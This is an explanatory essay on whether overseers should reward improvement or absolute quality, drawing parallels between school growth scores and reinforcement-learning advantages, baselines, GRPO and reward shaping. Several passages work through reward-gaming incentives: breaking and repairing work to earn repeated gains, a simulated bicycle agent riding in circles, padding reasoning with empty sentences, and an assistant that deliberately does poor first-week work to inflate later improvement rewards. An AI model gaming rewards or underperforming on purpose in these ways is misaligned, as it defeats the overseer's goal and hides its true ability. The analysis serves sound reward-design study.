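# Should AI overseers reward improvement or absolute quality of behavior?

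## Growth and status scores in schools, reward and advantage in machine learning

When an AI system is trained, an overseer usually scores its behavior so that high-scoring behavior becomes more common. The overseer may be a person, a model or a program. It can score how good the behavior is, or how much better it is than some point of comparison. Schools have faced the same choice for decades. A status score records how well pupils perform at one point in time, and a growth score records how much the same pupils' performance has changed. Governments have used both to judge teachers and schools. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from numerical scores, has a similar pair of quantities, called reward and advantage.

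Two learners take a test in autumn and a comparable one in spring. Learner A goes from 40 to 60, and Learner B scores 85 both times. Which learner deserves the higher score?

Suppose pupil A's score rises from 40 to 60, while pupil B gets 85 for everything. If the score is used to certify people, for example to decide who may fly a plane, B deserves the certificate and A's progress is irrelevant. If it is used to compare their teachers, A's gain looks like better evidence of good teaching, provided that pupils who start at 40 do not usually gain thirty points, because B's 85 may be the result of earlier teachers or B's parents. If it is used to teach, neither 60 nor 85 is much use alone. To know which habits to keep, learners need to know whether a particular piece of work was better or worse than usual, and B cannot learn this from getting the same score every time. The Center for Assessment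 (2025), which advises US states on testing, recommends that states agree on their most important values before they evaluate growth models, since those values can conflict.

### Status, gain, conditional growth and improvement

Castellano and Ho (2013), in *A Practitioner’s Guide to Growth Models*, define status as the performance of a pupil or group at a single point in time, and growth as the performance of the same pupil or group over two or more points. In their invented example, a school's third graders average 320 in mathematics in 2007, which is a status score. The third graders of 2008 average 380. Castellano and Ho call this 60-point rise improvement, but it compares different children, so a change in who enrolled could explain it. The 2007 third graders average 450 as fourth graders in 2008, and this 130-point rise counts as growth because it follows the same children.

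The most basic growth score is the simple gain, which is the later score minus the earlier one. Learner A gains 20 and learner B gains 0. The subtraction makes sense only if both tests use a common scale, which test designers call a vertical scale, and even then equal gains need not mean equal achievements. The Center for Assessment's *Student Growth Measures for Accountability* gives the example of a runner who takes two minutes off a mile. That is good progress for a beginner who runs a ten-minute mile, but it would move a six-minute runner from the back of a high-school race to the front. Typical gains also vary with age. Ho and Polikoff (2025), in *Test-Based Accountability in K–12 Education*, warn that a larger average gain in one grade may be due more to how children develop than to their schools.

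Conditional growth deals with this by changing the point of comparison. Instead of subtracting a pupil's earlier score, the analyst subtracts the score that pupils with similar earlier results typically reach:

conditional growth = later score − expected later score, given the earlier score

Suppose pupils who start at 40 average 65 in spring, and pupils who start at 85 average 82. Learner A, who rose from 40 to 60, is then 5 points below expectation, and learner B, who stayed at 85, is 3 points above it. B has the better conditional growth, even though only A improved. If the pupils who start at 40 had averaged only 50, the same score of 60 would have put A 10 points above expectation and well ahead of B in conditional growth.

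The student growth percentile, which many US states use, reports the same idea as a rank. Haertel (2010), in *Student Growth Data for Productivity Indicator Systems*, describes the method as grouping pupils by pretest score, then finding each pupil's percentile rank within the group on the later test. A pupil at the middle of the group gets 50. The method needs no vertical scale because it uses only the order of the scores. In practice, few pupils share an exact score history, so analysts estimate the ranks with a statistical model. Ho and Polikoff note that ranking the residuals from an ordinary linear regression gives much the same answer. A pupil with a high status score can still have a low growth percentile. Castellano and Ho describe a pupil who is at the 80th percentile of all pupils but whose past scores were higher still, so the pupil's conditional growth is below expectation.

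Conditional scores also depend on which variables are used to calculate the expected score. Castellano and Ho point out that adding a second year of past scores, or a pupil's family income, changes the meaning of the result as well as its precision. With simple gains, more years of data just give a better estimate of the same average gain.

Value-added models apply conditional growth to teachers and schools. The analyst averages the conditional growth of a teacher's pupils, often after adjusting for other characteristics, and treats the result as that teacher's effect compared with an average teacher's. Haertel doubts that past scores alone can support this causal claim. A young pupil in a gifted class and an older pupil in a regular class may have the same pretest score, but the younger one will probably learn faster, whoever teaches them. Ho and Polikoff, however, cite experiments in which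 researchers randomly assigned pupils to teachers and found effects statistically indistinguishable from the value-added estimates. They add that the estimates correlate only weakly from year to year, and that more evidence would be useful on whether they are biased when the tests carry high stakes.

### Why school accountability moved toward growth

The main argument against status scores was that they largely reflect which pupils a school enrolls. Haertel gives the example of a highly effective school for low-income pupils who are still learning English. Its test scores may be lower than those of a mediocre school with better-off pupils, so anyone who ranks the two by average score will praise and blame the wrong staff.

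US federal policy nonetheless began by measuring status. The No Child Left Behind Act, passed in 2001, judged schools mainly by the percentage of pupils who scored as "proficient", with a target of 100% by 2014. Ho and Polikoff call this percentage an obviously poor proxy for school quality, because it mixes the school's contribution with what pupils had already learned and what they learned elsewhere. The measure also gave schools a reason to concentrate on pupils just below the proficiency cutoff. The law's one allowance for progress was the "safe harbor" rule, which let a school that missed its target pass if the share of pupils below proficient fell by a tenth in a year. For example, a school with 50% of pupils proficient one year could pass with 55% the next, even if its target was 75%. In Castellano and Ho's terms, this was improvement and not growth, because the rule compared one year's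 pupils with the previous year's instead of following the same pupils over time.

In 2005 the Department of Education invited states to try growth models. It never defined growth, and it still required all pupils to be proficient by 2014, so growth was only another way to meet a fixed standard. Waivers from 2011 required states to include some measure of growth, though only about half used the growth of individual pupils. Under the Every Student Succeeds Act of 2015, 47 states and Washington, DC, count growth, usually alongside proficiency.

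Some states assigned points to both growth and status. Ho and Polikoff reproduce the table that Delaware used in 2009–2010 to reward schools for pupils' growth below the proficiency standard and for their status above it. A pupil who climbed from the lowest level, 1A, to level 2A earned the school 225 points. A pupil who stayed proficient earned 300, and one who stayed at any lower level earned nothing.

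England took a similar path. Leckie and Goldstein, in *The evolution of school league tables in England 1992-2016*, record that for most of that period the headline measure of attainment was the percentage of pupils with five or more good GCSEs, the exams pupils take at about 16. The government also published a measure of progress, which it replaced three times: value-added from 2002, contextual value-added from 2006, expected progress from 2011 and Progress 8 from 2016. Progress 8, which compares pupils' results with those of pupils who had similar attainment when they started secondary school, became the headline measure of school performance.

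However, PolicyBristol (2017), a summary of Leckie and Goldstein's research, notes that Progress 8 adjusts only for pupils' prior attainment, and that differences in schools' social and demographic intake are an important explanation for differences in their scores. The measure is again under review in the Department for Education's *Education for all* (2026), a consultation that opened on November 30. Kenney (2026), in *DfE to ‘carefully monitor’ progress 8 reforms, minister says*, reports a minister's promise to monitor whether the coming changes keep a broad curriculum open to all pupils.

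There has long been a case for status scores too. Haertel recalls that in the 1970s large US cities compared their results with norms for large cities, which may have been fairer to the districts but may also have bred complacency about low achievement. A school can show respectable growth every year while its pupils leave without the skills they need, and Haertel thinks the level they finally reach is what matters.

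### Policy, reward, value and advantage

A reinforcement learner faces a situation, chooses an action and receives a number. Its policy is its current rule for choosing, in the form of a probability for each available action. The reward is the number that training tries to make as large as possible over time. The value of a situation s, written V(s), is the total reward that the learner can expect from there on if it follows its current policy. The action value, Q(s,a), is the total it can expect if it first takes action a and follows its policy afterwards. The advantage is the difference between them:

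A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s)

A positive advantage means that the action is better than what the learner would do on average in the same situation.

A coding assistant repairing a faulty program might receive a reward of 1 if the repaired program passes every test and 0 otherwise. It can patch the code immediately, read the failing test first, or rewrite the whole file.

| Action | Probability under current policy | Q: chance of passing | Advantage |
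|---|---|---|---|
| Patch at once | 0.5 | 0.40 | −0.08 |
| Read the failing test first | 0.3 | 0.80 | +0.32 |
| Rewrite the file | 0.2 | 0.20 | −0.28 |

The value of the situation is the average of the three Q figures, weighted by how often the learner picks each action: 0.5 × 0.40 + 0.3 × 0.80 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.48. Subtracting 0.48 from each Q gives the last column. Patching at once succeeds four times in ten but has a negative advantage, because the learner succeeds more often than that on average.

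The 0.48 is a baseline, the number against which a score is measured. Using it makes learning steadier and, as the next section proves, does not change which policy is best. The baseline rises as the learner improves. Suppose that training shifts the probabilities to 0.10, 0.85 and 0.05 while the Q figures stay the same. The value rises to 0.73, and the advantage of reading the test first shrinks from 0.32 to 0.07. The action is as good as before, but its advantage is smaller because the learner now usually takes it.

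Real training rarely has access to Q, so the algorithm takes a single outcome, 1 or 0, and subtracts an estimate of the value. An attempt in which the assistant reads the test scores 1 − 0.48 = 0.52 if it succeeds and 0 − 0.48 = −0.48 if it fails. Such attempts succeed eight times in ten, so their scores average 0.32, the true advantage.

### How a language model learns from scores

A language model writes text piece by piece, and its policy is the set of probabilities it gives to each possible next piece. The model first learns to predict large amounts of text, then goes through post-training. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, distinguishes supervised fine-tuning, where the model imitates good examples, from preference tuning, where a learned judge approximates human preferences, and from training with verifiable rewards, where a program such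 as a unit test or an exact-match check scores the answer. When training uses scores, the model writes an answer and the judge or program gives it a score, called the reward. The algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the pieces of the answer slightly more likely if the answer is better than a baseline, and slightly less likely if it is worse. Many systems estimate the baseline with a second network, called the critic, but group-relative training doesn't use one. Verma traces its best-known form, GRPO, to the DeepSeekMath paper, which introduced it to reduce the resources needed for training. In GRPO, the model answers the same question several times, and each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation.

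Suppose the model answers a question eight times and gets it right twice. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. On an easier question, with six right answers out of eight, a right answer gets only +0.58 and a wrong one −1.73, so success counts for more on questions the model usually gets wrong. If all eight answers are right, or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. Learner B, who scores 85 every time, is in this position. The zero leaves B's probabilities unchanged, so it isn't a penalty.

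### The parallel and its limits

| In schools | In reinforcement learning | Common feature | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status score | Reward | Rates how good performance is | Status describes a pupil or school; a reward attaches to a single step or attempt |
| Growth score, especially conditional growth | Advantage | Result minus a point of comparison | Growth spans two dates; advantage compares actions under one policy |
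| Pretest, or the result it predicts | Baseline, such as the value or the group average | Number from which the score is measured | A pretest stays put; a baseline follows the learner |

Advantage, Q(s,a) − V(s), does not measure change over time. Both terms describe the current policy, so a learner that got worse all week still has actions with positive advantages today. Castellano and Ho's definition of growth requires two points in time, so advantage is not a growth score by that definition. Its arithmetic resembles that of conditional growth, where the analyst subtracts the result expected in the circumstances from the actual result. A simple gain fits less well because it treats the old score as the expected result. The proper machine learning counterpart of a simple gain is an improvement reward, which is the difference between a later and an earlier result and can behave quite differently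 from an advantage.

In one respect, machine learning makes a fairer comparison than schools do. Haertel worries that growth percentiles compare pupils who have equal pretest scores but are not really alike, because the pretest contains error and the pupils differ in aptitude and in help at home. When one language model answers the same question eight times, all the answers come from the same network in the same state, so their scores differ only through chance in the sampling and any error in the scoring.

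The two fields also apply the incentive to different parties. Ho and Polikoff describe school accountability as a chain in which states hold districts and schools responsible, and schools hold teachers and pupils responsible. Value-added scores and averaged growth percentiles mostly affect the adults. A growth score changes what happens in a classroom only when a teacher or head teacher decides to teach differently, spend more time on certain pupils or, in some cases, cheat. In reinforcement learning, the score acts on the learner directly, with no teacher in between whose motives matter. Much of the evidence from school accountability therefore concerns how professionals respond to targets, and it applies to AI training only where the learner could respond in the same way. Trials that reward pupils themselves are a closer match to AI training.

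A teacher who knows that this year's results will be next year's starting point has a reason to keep them down, and Ho and Polikoff list the incentive to deflate earlier scores among the drawbacks of value-added models. A model trained through step-by-step updates need not have such an incentive. In standard methods, an update makes an action more likely because of the reward that followed it within the same attempt. A poor answer today may lower tomorrow's baseline, but the update doesn't reward it for that. This protection depends on how the designer sets up the reward and how far ahead the model can plan. If a single attempt includes both the "before" and "after" measurements, a bad start followed by a recovery can earn more reward than good work throughout.

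## Whether a comparison changes the goal or only the learning step

An overseer can set the reward first and subtract a baseline only when the algorithm computes the learner's update, or it can use the difference itself as the reward. The subtraction is the same in both cases, but using the difference as the reward can change which behavior earns the most reward. Subtracting the baseline only in the update leaves the best behavior unchanged, provided that the baseline meets one condition.

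### Why subtracting a baseline leaves the goal alone

Let θ stand for the numbers inside the learner that training adjusts, and π(a|s) for the probability that its policy gives to action a in situation s. The goal, J, is the average reward that the policy earns. To raise it, the algorithm needs the gradient ∇J, the direction of change in θ that increases J fastest. For a single choice in situation s, where action a earns R(a):

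J = Σ π(a|s) R(a)

∇J = Σ ∇π(a|s) R(a) = Σ π(a|s) ∇log π(a|s) R(a) = E[∇log π(a|s) R(a)]

The sums run over all the actions, and E means the average over actions drawn from the policy. The second step works because the gradient of a logarithm, ∇log π, equals ∇π divided by π. The last form is useful because the learner can estimate it by acting, multiplying each reward by ∇log π for the action it took, and averaging the results.

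Now subtract a baseline b(s) from every reward. The average update changes by the average of ∇log π(a|s) b(s), which is zero:

E[∇log π(a|s) b(s)] = b(s) Σ π(a|s) ∇log π(a|s) = b(s) Σ ∇π(a|s) = b(s) ∇1 = 0

The probabilities of all the actions always add up to 1, so when a change in θ raises some of them, it lowers others by the same total. A baseline subtracted equally from every action's reward therefore cancels out on average. The baseline can depend on the situation, but if it differed between actions, it could not be factored out of the sum over actions. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) derives this for a language model that writes one token at a time. There the baseline can depend on the question and everything the model has written so far, but not on the token it is about to choose.

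The baseline does change the noise in the updates. Suppose a learner has two actions, worth 8 and 9, and a logistic policy with one adjustable number θ. It picks the better action with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), so at θ = 0 it picks each action half the time. There, ∇log π is 1 − p = 0.5 after the better action and −p = −0.5 after the worse one, and the true gradient is p(1 − p) × (9 − 8) = 0.25. Each row below gives the learner's update after either action.

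| Baseline | Update after the 9 | Update after the 8 | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (raw scores) | +4.5 | −4.0 | 0.25 | 18.06 |
| 8.5 | +0.25 | +0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 20 | −5.5 | +6.0 | 0.25 | 33.06 |

With raw scores, the learner strongly reinforces whatever it has just done, because both scores are large and positive. The updates favor the 9 only slightly, and only on average. Their standard deviation is 4.25, 17 times their mean of 0.25, so the learner would need 289 attempts to bring the standard error of its average down to the size of the gradient. With a baseline of 8.5, every update equals the gradient. A poorly chosen baseline of 20 makes the updates noisier than raw scores do, but their mean is still 0.25.

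The algorithm has to treat the baseline as a fixed number when it computes an update, even if the baseline is the current policy's value and rises as the learner improves. If an overseer made average advantage the goal, no policy would score better than any other, because every policy's average advantage over its own actions is zero. For the coding assistant that patches, reads the test or rewrites the file, multiplying each action's probability by its advantage and adding the results gives 0.5 × (−0.08) + 0.3 × 0.32 + 0.2 × (−0.28) = 0.

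### Baselines that depend on the action

Suppose an overseer scores each action against that action's own record. If one action is worth its usual 9 and the other its usual 8, both score zero, and the learner never finds out which is better. If the worse action has recently improved and the overseer still expects 7 from it, that action scores 1 while the better one scores 0. The updates toward the better action are then 0 and −0.5, with a mean of −0.25, so the learner moves toward the action worth 8. An overseer makes this mistake when it praises the most improved method but the learner has to choose between methods.

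The average used in group-relative training also appears to break the rule, because it includes the score it is subtracted from, but the effect is small. Bay and Yearick (2026) show in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that subtracting the average of all G attempts gives exactly (G − 1)/G times the result of subtracting the average of the other attempts. With eight attempts, every advantage is seven eighths of its proper size, which a slightly larger learning step corrects.

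Discarding groups in which all the answers are right, or all wrong, causes a subtler distortion. If a model solves a question 5% of the time, a right answer has a true advantage of 0.95. But any group of eight that survives the filter contains at least one right answer, so its average is at least 0.125 and the estimated advantage is at most 0.875. On a question that the model solves 95% of the time, the estimate is too high instead. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) analyzes this bias and proves that dividing by the group's standard deviation rescales the bias but doesn't remove it. Unanimous groups would have added nothing to the update, so for right-or-wrong rewards the error affects how much a question counts, not which answers the model learns to prefer.

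A baseline can also come from the learner's own earlier attempt, much like a school pretest. In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) have a model answer a question, read a written critique and revise its answer. Because users won't supply critiques, the method trains the model to give the revised answer on its first attempt. Suppose two of eight first answers are right and all eight revisions are right. If the baseline is the average revision score, every revision has an advantage of zero and the model learns nothing. When 95% of revisions are right, this happens in about two thirds of groups of eight. If the baseline is instead the average first-answer score, 0.25, each correct revision has an advantage of +0.75. The overseer could also subtract each answer's own first score, which gives six revisions +1 and two of them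 0. The average is the same, but Song and colleagues warn that this method may be noisier because it includes random variation from both attempts.

They prove that the first-answer average leaves the gradient correct, as long as the algorithm weights each revision by how likely the model would have been to write it without the critique. In their experiments, the weights added so much noise that training went better without them, so their final method drops the weights and loses the exact guarantee. The baseline is safe because the algorithm does not reward the model for the gap between its two answers, which the model could widen by making its first answer worse.

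### Dividing by the spread of scores

GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards. Liu and colleagues say this causes a "question-level difficulty bias", because it gives more weight to very easy and very hard questions, where rewards vary little. Their alternative, Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO Done Right"), leaves out the division.

Bay and Yearick calculate the size of the effect for right-or-wrong rewards. If k of G answers are right, the standard deviation is √(k(G − k))/G. The group's update pushes the model from its wrong answers toward its right ones. Without the division, the size of this push is the square of the standard deviation, so dividing by the standard deviation leaves the standard deviation itself. The division doubles the push, from 0.25 to 0.50, when four of eight answers are right, and triples it, from 0.11 to 0.33, when one of eight is right.

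In large groups, dividing by the standard deviation amounts to changing the goal. Dr. GRPO, which omits this division, raises the average success rate p, while GRPO raises the average of 2 arcsin √p. This curve is steepest near 0 and 1, so gains on very hard or very easy questions count for more. Going from 5% to 11% success on a hard question counts for more than going from 50% to 60% on a middling one, even though the second gains more correct answers. Both goals reach their maximum when the model solves everything, but they differ when progress on some questions competes with progress on others, as it usually does when one network handles them all. School accountability offers a rough parallel, since judging schools by their percentage of proficient pupils made gains by pupils just below the cutoff count the most.

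How much dividing by the standard deviation matters depends on the questions. Bay and Yearick applied their formulas to Big-Math, a set of 215,608 mathematics problems with recorded solve rates for an 8-billion-parameter model. With very large groups, the division would raise the share of learning effort on problems solved less than 10% or more than 90% of the time from 13.9% to 24.7%. In their simulated training run, with the usual groups of eight, the share rose only from 14.3% to 17.0%, because the eight answers to such a problem are often all right or all wrong. Even so, GRPO brought the hardest quarter of problems to an average solve rate of 0.99, against 0.88 for Dr. GRPO, which omits the division. The simulation gave each of its 6,000 problems a separate one-number policy, so learning one problem could not interfere with learning another. Dividing also makes every step at least twice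 as long, so part of GRPO's lead may come from faster learning.

Results for language models are mixed. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) trains models to express doubt in line with their confidence, and reports that removing the division raised scores by 0.06 on average across tasks. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) examines why some hard prompts seem to teach a model nothing, and finds that the division was not holding them back. When a hard prompt gave a usable group, the division multiplied its advantages by about 17% more than those of easy prompts. But hard prompts gave usable groups less often, in 2.14 steps per run compared with 5.26 for easy ones. For an overseer who wants progress on hard tasks, getting at least one success in the group may matter more than the choice of formula.

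Liu and colleagues also remove GRPO's division by answer length. Under that division, a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens (the units of text a model produces) gets a tenth of the penalty per token that a 100-token wrong answer gets, so training favors long wrong answers over short ones. When they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics without either division, its wrong answers became much shorter. The scoring may therefore have caused some of the growth in answer length that researchers had taken as a sign of deeper reasoning.

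Replacing scores with ranks goes further. Niu, He and colleagues (2026) propose this in *From Absolute to Relative*, partly because groups whose answers all get the same score waste so much computation. One of their schemes gives the best answer in a group 1, the worst 0 and the rest evenly spaced values in between. If all eight answers are correct, four still fall below the average of 0.5, and training makes them less likely. Niu and colleagues therefore limit the penalty on correct answers. Ranks also discard the size of the difference between scores. Suppose one approach earns 10 points four times in ten and otherwise nothing, while another always earns 3. The first averages 4 points, but the second wins six comparisons out of ten, so a learner rewarded for rank will choose the second. Student growth percentiles also rely on order alone, and can likewise favor steady small gains over rarer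 large ones.

### When improvement is the reward

Now let the overseer pay for improvement directly. Let q₀, q₁, …, q_T be the quality of a piece of work at successive checks, and let the reward at each check be the change since the previous one. The total is

(q₁ − q₀) + (q₂ − q₁) + … + (q_T − q_{T−1}) = q_T − q₀

When each change in score is rewarded, the rewards form a telescoping sum: the intermediate scores cancel, leaving the final score minus the starting score. If a coding assistant's program passes 2, then 5, then 4, then 9 of ten tests, the assistant earns +3, −1 and +5, a total of 7, or 9 − 2. As long as the learner can't influence where it starts, it earns the most by finishing with the best possible work.

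Rewarding improvement preserves the goal only if the goal was final quality. An overseer who wants a website to work all day should reward every hour that it works. Under an improvement reward, a site that is down until the last minute of the day gets the same total reward as one that comes up at nine in the morning and stays up.

The cancellation also requires the overseer to penalize losses at the same rate as it rewards gains. Suppose quality goes 0, 5, 0, 5. If losses count, the total reward is 5 − 5 + 5 = 5, the same as for reaching 5 and staying there. If the overseer rewards gains and ignores losses, the total is 10, while reaching 5 and staying there still yields 5. Each further collapse and recovery adds another 5, so the learner gets the most reward by repeatedly breaking the work and repairing it. An overseer can create this incentive by accident, for instance by praising improvements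 and saying nothing about declines when the algorithm treats praise as reward.

Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm ran into this problem in 1998, when they trained a learner to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. At first they rewarded it for driving toward the goal but did not punish it for driving away, and it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 meters around the starting point. Klassen (2016) quotes their account in a set of lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, and reduces the problem to a short track. The learner loses 1 point for every move and earns 100 for reaching the goal. With a bonus of 3 for each move in the right direction, a step forward gains 2 points and a step back loses 1. Going back and forth then earns 1 point per round trip, and a learner that never stops will eventually collect more than the 100 points at the goal. If each step back also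 loses an extra 3 points, the round trip loses 2, as it did before the bonus.

### Potential-based shaping

Klassen's repair is an instance of a general theorem, which Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved. They studied reward shaping, in which a designer adds extra rewards to guide a learner toward a goal that it would otherwise take too long to find. Give every situation s a number Φ(s), its potential, that expresses how promising it looks. Let γ be the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 by which a reward loses value for each step that the learner has to wait. For a move from s to s′, add the shaping reward

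F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Adding a potential-based reward leaves the set of best policies unchanged. This holds even if the potential is inaccurate, though a poor one may slow learning. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) restates the result that the extra reward must take this form if the designer wants the guarantee without knowing anything about the task's rewards or how its situations lead to one another. Ng and colleagues trace well-known "bugs" in shaping to rewards that lacked this form.

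The proof is another telescoping sum. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, writes it out for an attempt that passes through situations s₀ to s_N:

total with shaping = total without shaping + γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

The learner cannot change Φ(s₀), because it has not acted yet. If the attempt never ends, the other extra term shrinks to zero as long as γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. Going around a loop then gains nothing. With γ = 0.9, moving from a potential of 0 to one of 10 earns 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9, and moving back earns 0 − 10 = −10, which is worth −9 because it comes one step later. Shaping rewards can still be positive on every step of a loop. A learner that stands still at a potential of −10 receives +1 each step, which adds up to 10 after discounting, but any other route from the same start would also collect 10 in total.

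The theorem is related to the baseline proof. Shaping changes the value of each action under the best policy from Q(s,a) to Q(s,a) − Φ(s), subtracting the same amount for every action in a given situation. Klassen notes that the same identity holds for any policy, so near-best policies stay near-best. If the designer could set Φ(s) to the value of the situation under the best policy, the action values would become advantages, and a learner could choose well by looking just one step ahead. In practice, designers estimate that value. Ng and colleagues used a grid where each attempted move succeeded with probability 0.8, so they set the potential to minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8.

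For attempts that end, the theorem needs a condition on the final state, because γᴺΦ(s_N) depends on what the learner did. Grześ gives an example with two possible endings, the first earning 0 and the second 100. If their potentials are 1,000 and 10, the learner receives 1,000γ for entering the first and 100 + 10γ for entering the second, so it prefers the first, worse ending whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1. Setting the potential of every final state to zero prevents this. Final states include any state where the designer cuts an attempt short, for example because time has run out.

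If the potential is set to zero at the end, the last step cancels the progress rewards that the learner collected along the way. This is right when progress is only guidance toward some other reward, such as a point for passing a test. If improvement is the whole reward, the final quality has to stay in the sum because it is what the overseer is rewarding. A designer who adds a test reward to a progress reward and leaves the final quality in gives the learner two goals, which may conflict.

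### Paying for progress between reasoning steps

A language model solving a long problem may write hundreds of sentences before anything checks its answer, so researchers have tried scoring the steps in between, either by how good each step is or by how much it helps.

*Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) describes a method that scores each sentence of a small model's reasoning +1 if it is faithful to the source text and −1 if not. The model learned to write sentences that were correct but added nothing. Ten such sentences score 10 points without bringing the answer any closer, so the designers had to add a penalty for repeating earlier sentences. A progress reward would have given those sentences zero. In this case the absolute score distorted the goal because the total depended on how many steps the model wrote.

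The shaping theorem suggests using the chance of reaching the right answer as the potential. *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) uses the logarithm of that chance, calculated from the chance that each step is correct if all the earlier ones were. Suppose three steps have chances of 0.99, 0.70 and 0.95. Their rewards are the logarithms, about −0.01, −0.36 and −0.05, so the second step receives most of the penalty. The total, −0.42, is the logarithm of 0.66, the chance that all three steps are correct. Extra steps cannot raise the total, because no step's reward can be above zero.

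Other designs reward only gains. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) aims to shorten reasoning without cutting the useful parts. It measures how much each step raises the probability that the model gives to the correct answer, and steps that contribute no new information receive zero. If the overseer compares each step with the one before, a floor at zero means that a model could get worse, recover and be rewarded twice for the same gain, as in the sequence 0, 5, 0, 5. Comparing each step with the best level so far prevents this, because the second climb to 5 earns nothing. But the total reward then depends on the highest point reached, so a model that climbs to 5 and ends at 2 is still rewarded for 5.

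If all the step rewards in an answer are added into one total, the sum telescopes, which can make the individual rewards redundant. GRPO normally gives a whole answer a single score. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) defines a shaping reward as the difference between the reasoning scores of adjacent steps, and finds that for a complete answer it reduces to the score of the finished text. The intermediate differences can still help an algorithm that credits each step separately, but here they cancel before the model is updated.

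Some designers give up the guarantee on purpose. *Tev* (2026) trains agents on long tasks with a potential that equals 1 exactly when the program that checks the work accepts it, and rewards every change in that potential. The final potential is deliberately not set to zero, so that when a group of attempts all fail, the agent can still learn from which ones came closer. Any attempt that passes outscores any that fails, and a policy that always passes is best under either this progress reward or a pass/fail reward. But the two rewards can rank policies that sometimes fail differently. Suppose near misses score 0.9. A policy that passes half the time and otherwise gets nowhere averages 0.50, while one that passes 40% of the time and otherwise nearly succeeds averages 0.94. The second policy earns more progress reward, though it completes fewer tasks. That may be a sensible trade early in training,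 when the agent almost never passes. Later, an overseer who cares about completed tasks would want to reduce the reward for near misses.

### Can the learner influence the baseline?

A designer can check most comparisons by asking whether the learner can change the number the overseer subtracts, first within a single attempt and then across training.

| Number subtracted | Within an attempt | Across training | What the learner gains from |
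|---|---|---|---|
| Average of other attempts at the same task | No influence | Moves it, but standard updates give no credit for that | Good work |
| Quality of a draft that someone else wrote | No influence | No influence | A good final version |
| Quality of its own first draft, when the gap is the reward | Moves it | Moves it | A weak first draft and a good second one |
| Its own result last week, when the reward covers several weeks | No influence this week | Moves it | A weak first week |

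The check applies when the overseer only subtracts a baseline. If the overseer ignores losses, ranks the attempts or divides by their spread, the goal can change even when the learner has no control over the baseline.

Influence across training is harder to judge, because the baseline often changes for good reasons. Sources on shaping disagree about whether a changing potential is safe. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) cites a 2012 proof that the guarantee survives when the potential changes over time, so its method keeps refining the potential during training. *Length Value Model* (2026) advises keeping the potential fixed, and warns that the standard guarantee no longer applies directly if the designer updates the potential along with the policy. The telescoping sum explains much of this disagreement. The terms still cancel if the overseer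 subtracts the same number when the learner leaves a situation as it added when the learner arrived. If the overseer revises the potential in between, the terms leave a remainder, and a learner that can predict the revision can exploit it.

Suppose an assistant can do work of quality 8 every week, and its overseer rewards it each week for its improvement over the week before. If each training update considers only the current week's reward, last week's quality is fixed, so the assistant gets the most reward by doing its best. Now suppose the assistant remembers earlier weeks and training rewards it for the total of these rewards over three weeks. It gets 0 if its work scores 8 every week, but 6 if it scores 2 in the first week and 8 in the next two. The assistant therefore gets more reward if it does worse work in the first week.

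## Choosing the comparison: own past, similar peers or a fixed level

An overseer who scores by comparison has to choose what to compare with, and the choice can reverse a ranking. Learner A rose from 40 to 60, so it scores +20 against its own earlier result, −5 against similar peers and −10 against a fixed pass mark of 70. Learner B got 85 both times, so it scores 0, +3 and +15 on the same three comparisons.

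### What each comparison offers

Comparing a learner with its own earlier result is the easiest method to explain, and it lets even a learner that starts out weak earn a good score. But it doesn't account for other changes between the two tests. If the second test is easier, learners can seem to have improved when they haven't. A single earlier result is also a noisy baseline, and a learner that can influence it may gain by doing badly on the first test.

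Unlike a pupil, a language model can attempt the same task many times without learning or tiring in between. The average score on those attempts can serve as the comparison. It measures the model's current ability on that exact task, so nobody has to rate the questions for difficulty. But the average changes as the model changes, so the overseer needs another measurement to find out whether training is working.

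Comparing pupils with similar peers cancels out anything that affects them all equally, such as an unusually hard exam. But it can't show whether the group as a whole is doing well, because half the pupils rank in the lower half even in a year when they all learn a great deal. A developer could compare several models trained from the same starting point in the same way, but would have to pay to train them all.

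A frozen reference model is a fixed point that takes fewer resources. It is a copy that the developer saves at some date and never trains again, and its average score on each question can serve as the baseline. The learner can't influence this baseline, so subtracting it leaves the goal unchanged, and progress since that date stays visible. But the copy goes out of date. If it solves a question 25% of the time and the learner improves to 95%, nearly every attempt scores +0.75, and the scores barely distinguish one attempt from another. Rewarding the learner for beating the copy, instead of subtracting the copy's average, would change the goal, because a narrow win would earn as much as a large one.

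A fixed level needs only one test and no earlier records, and it means the same thing from year to year. But if there is only one level, learners far below it are unlikely to reach it and those far above it gain nothing by improving, which is one reason teachers tend to focus on pupils near a threshold.

### Pay for percentile

Two randomized trials have compared some of these options by paying teachers under different rules. Both included pay for percentile, a scheme the economists Barlevy and Neal described in 2012. The organizer groups pupils from many schools by starting score, ranks them within each group at the end of the year, and bases each teacher's pay on their pupils' ranks. In effect, teachers are paid according to their pupils' student growth percentiles.

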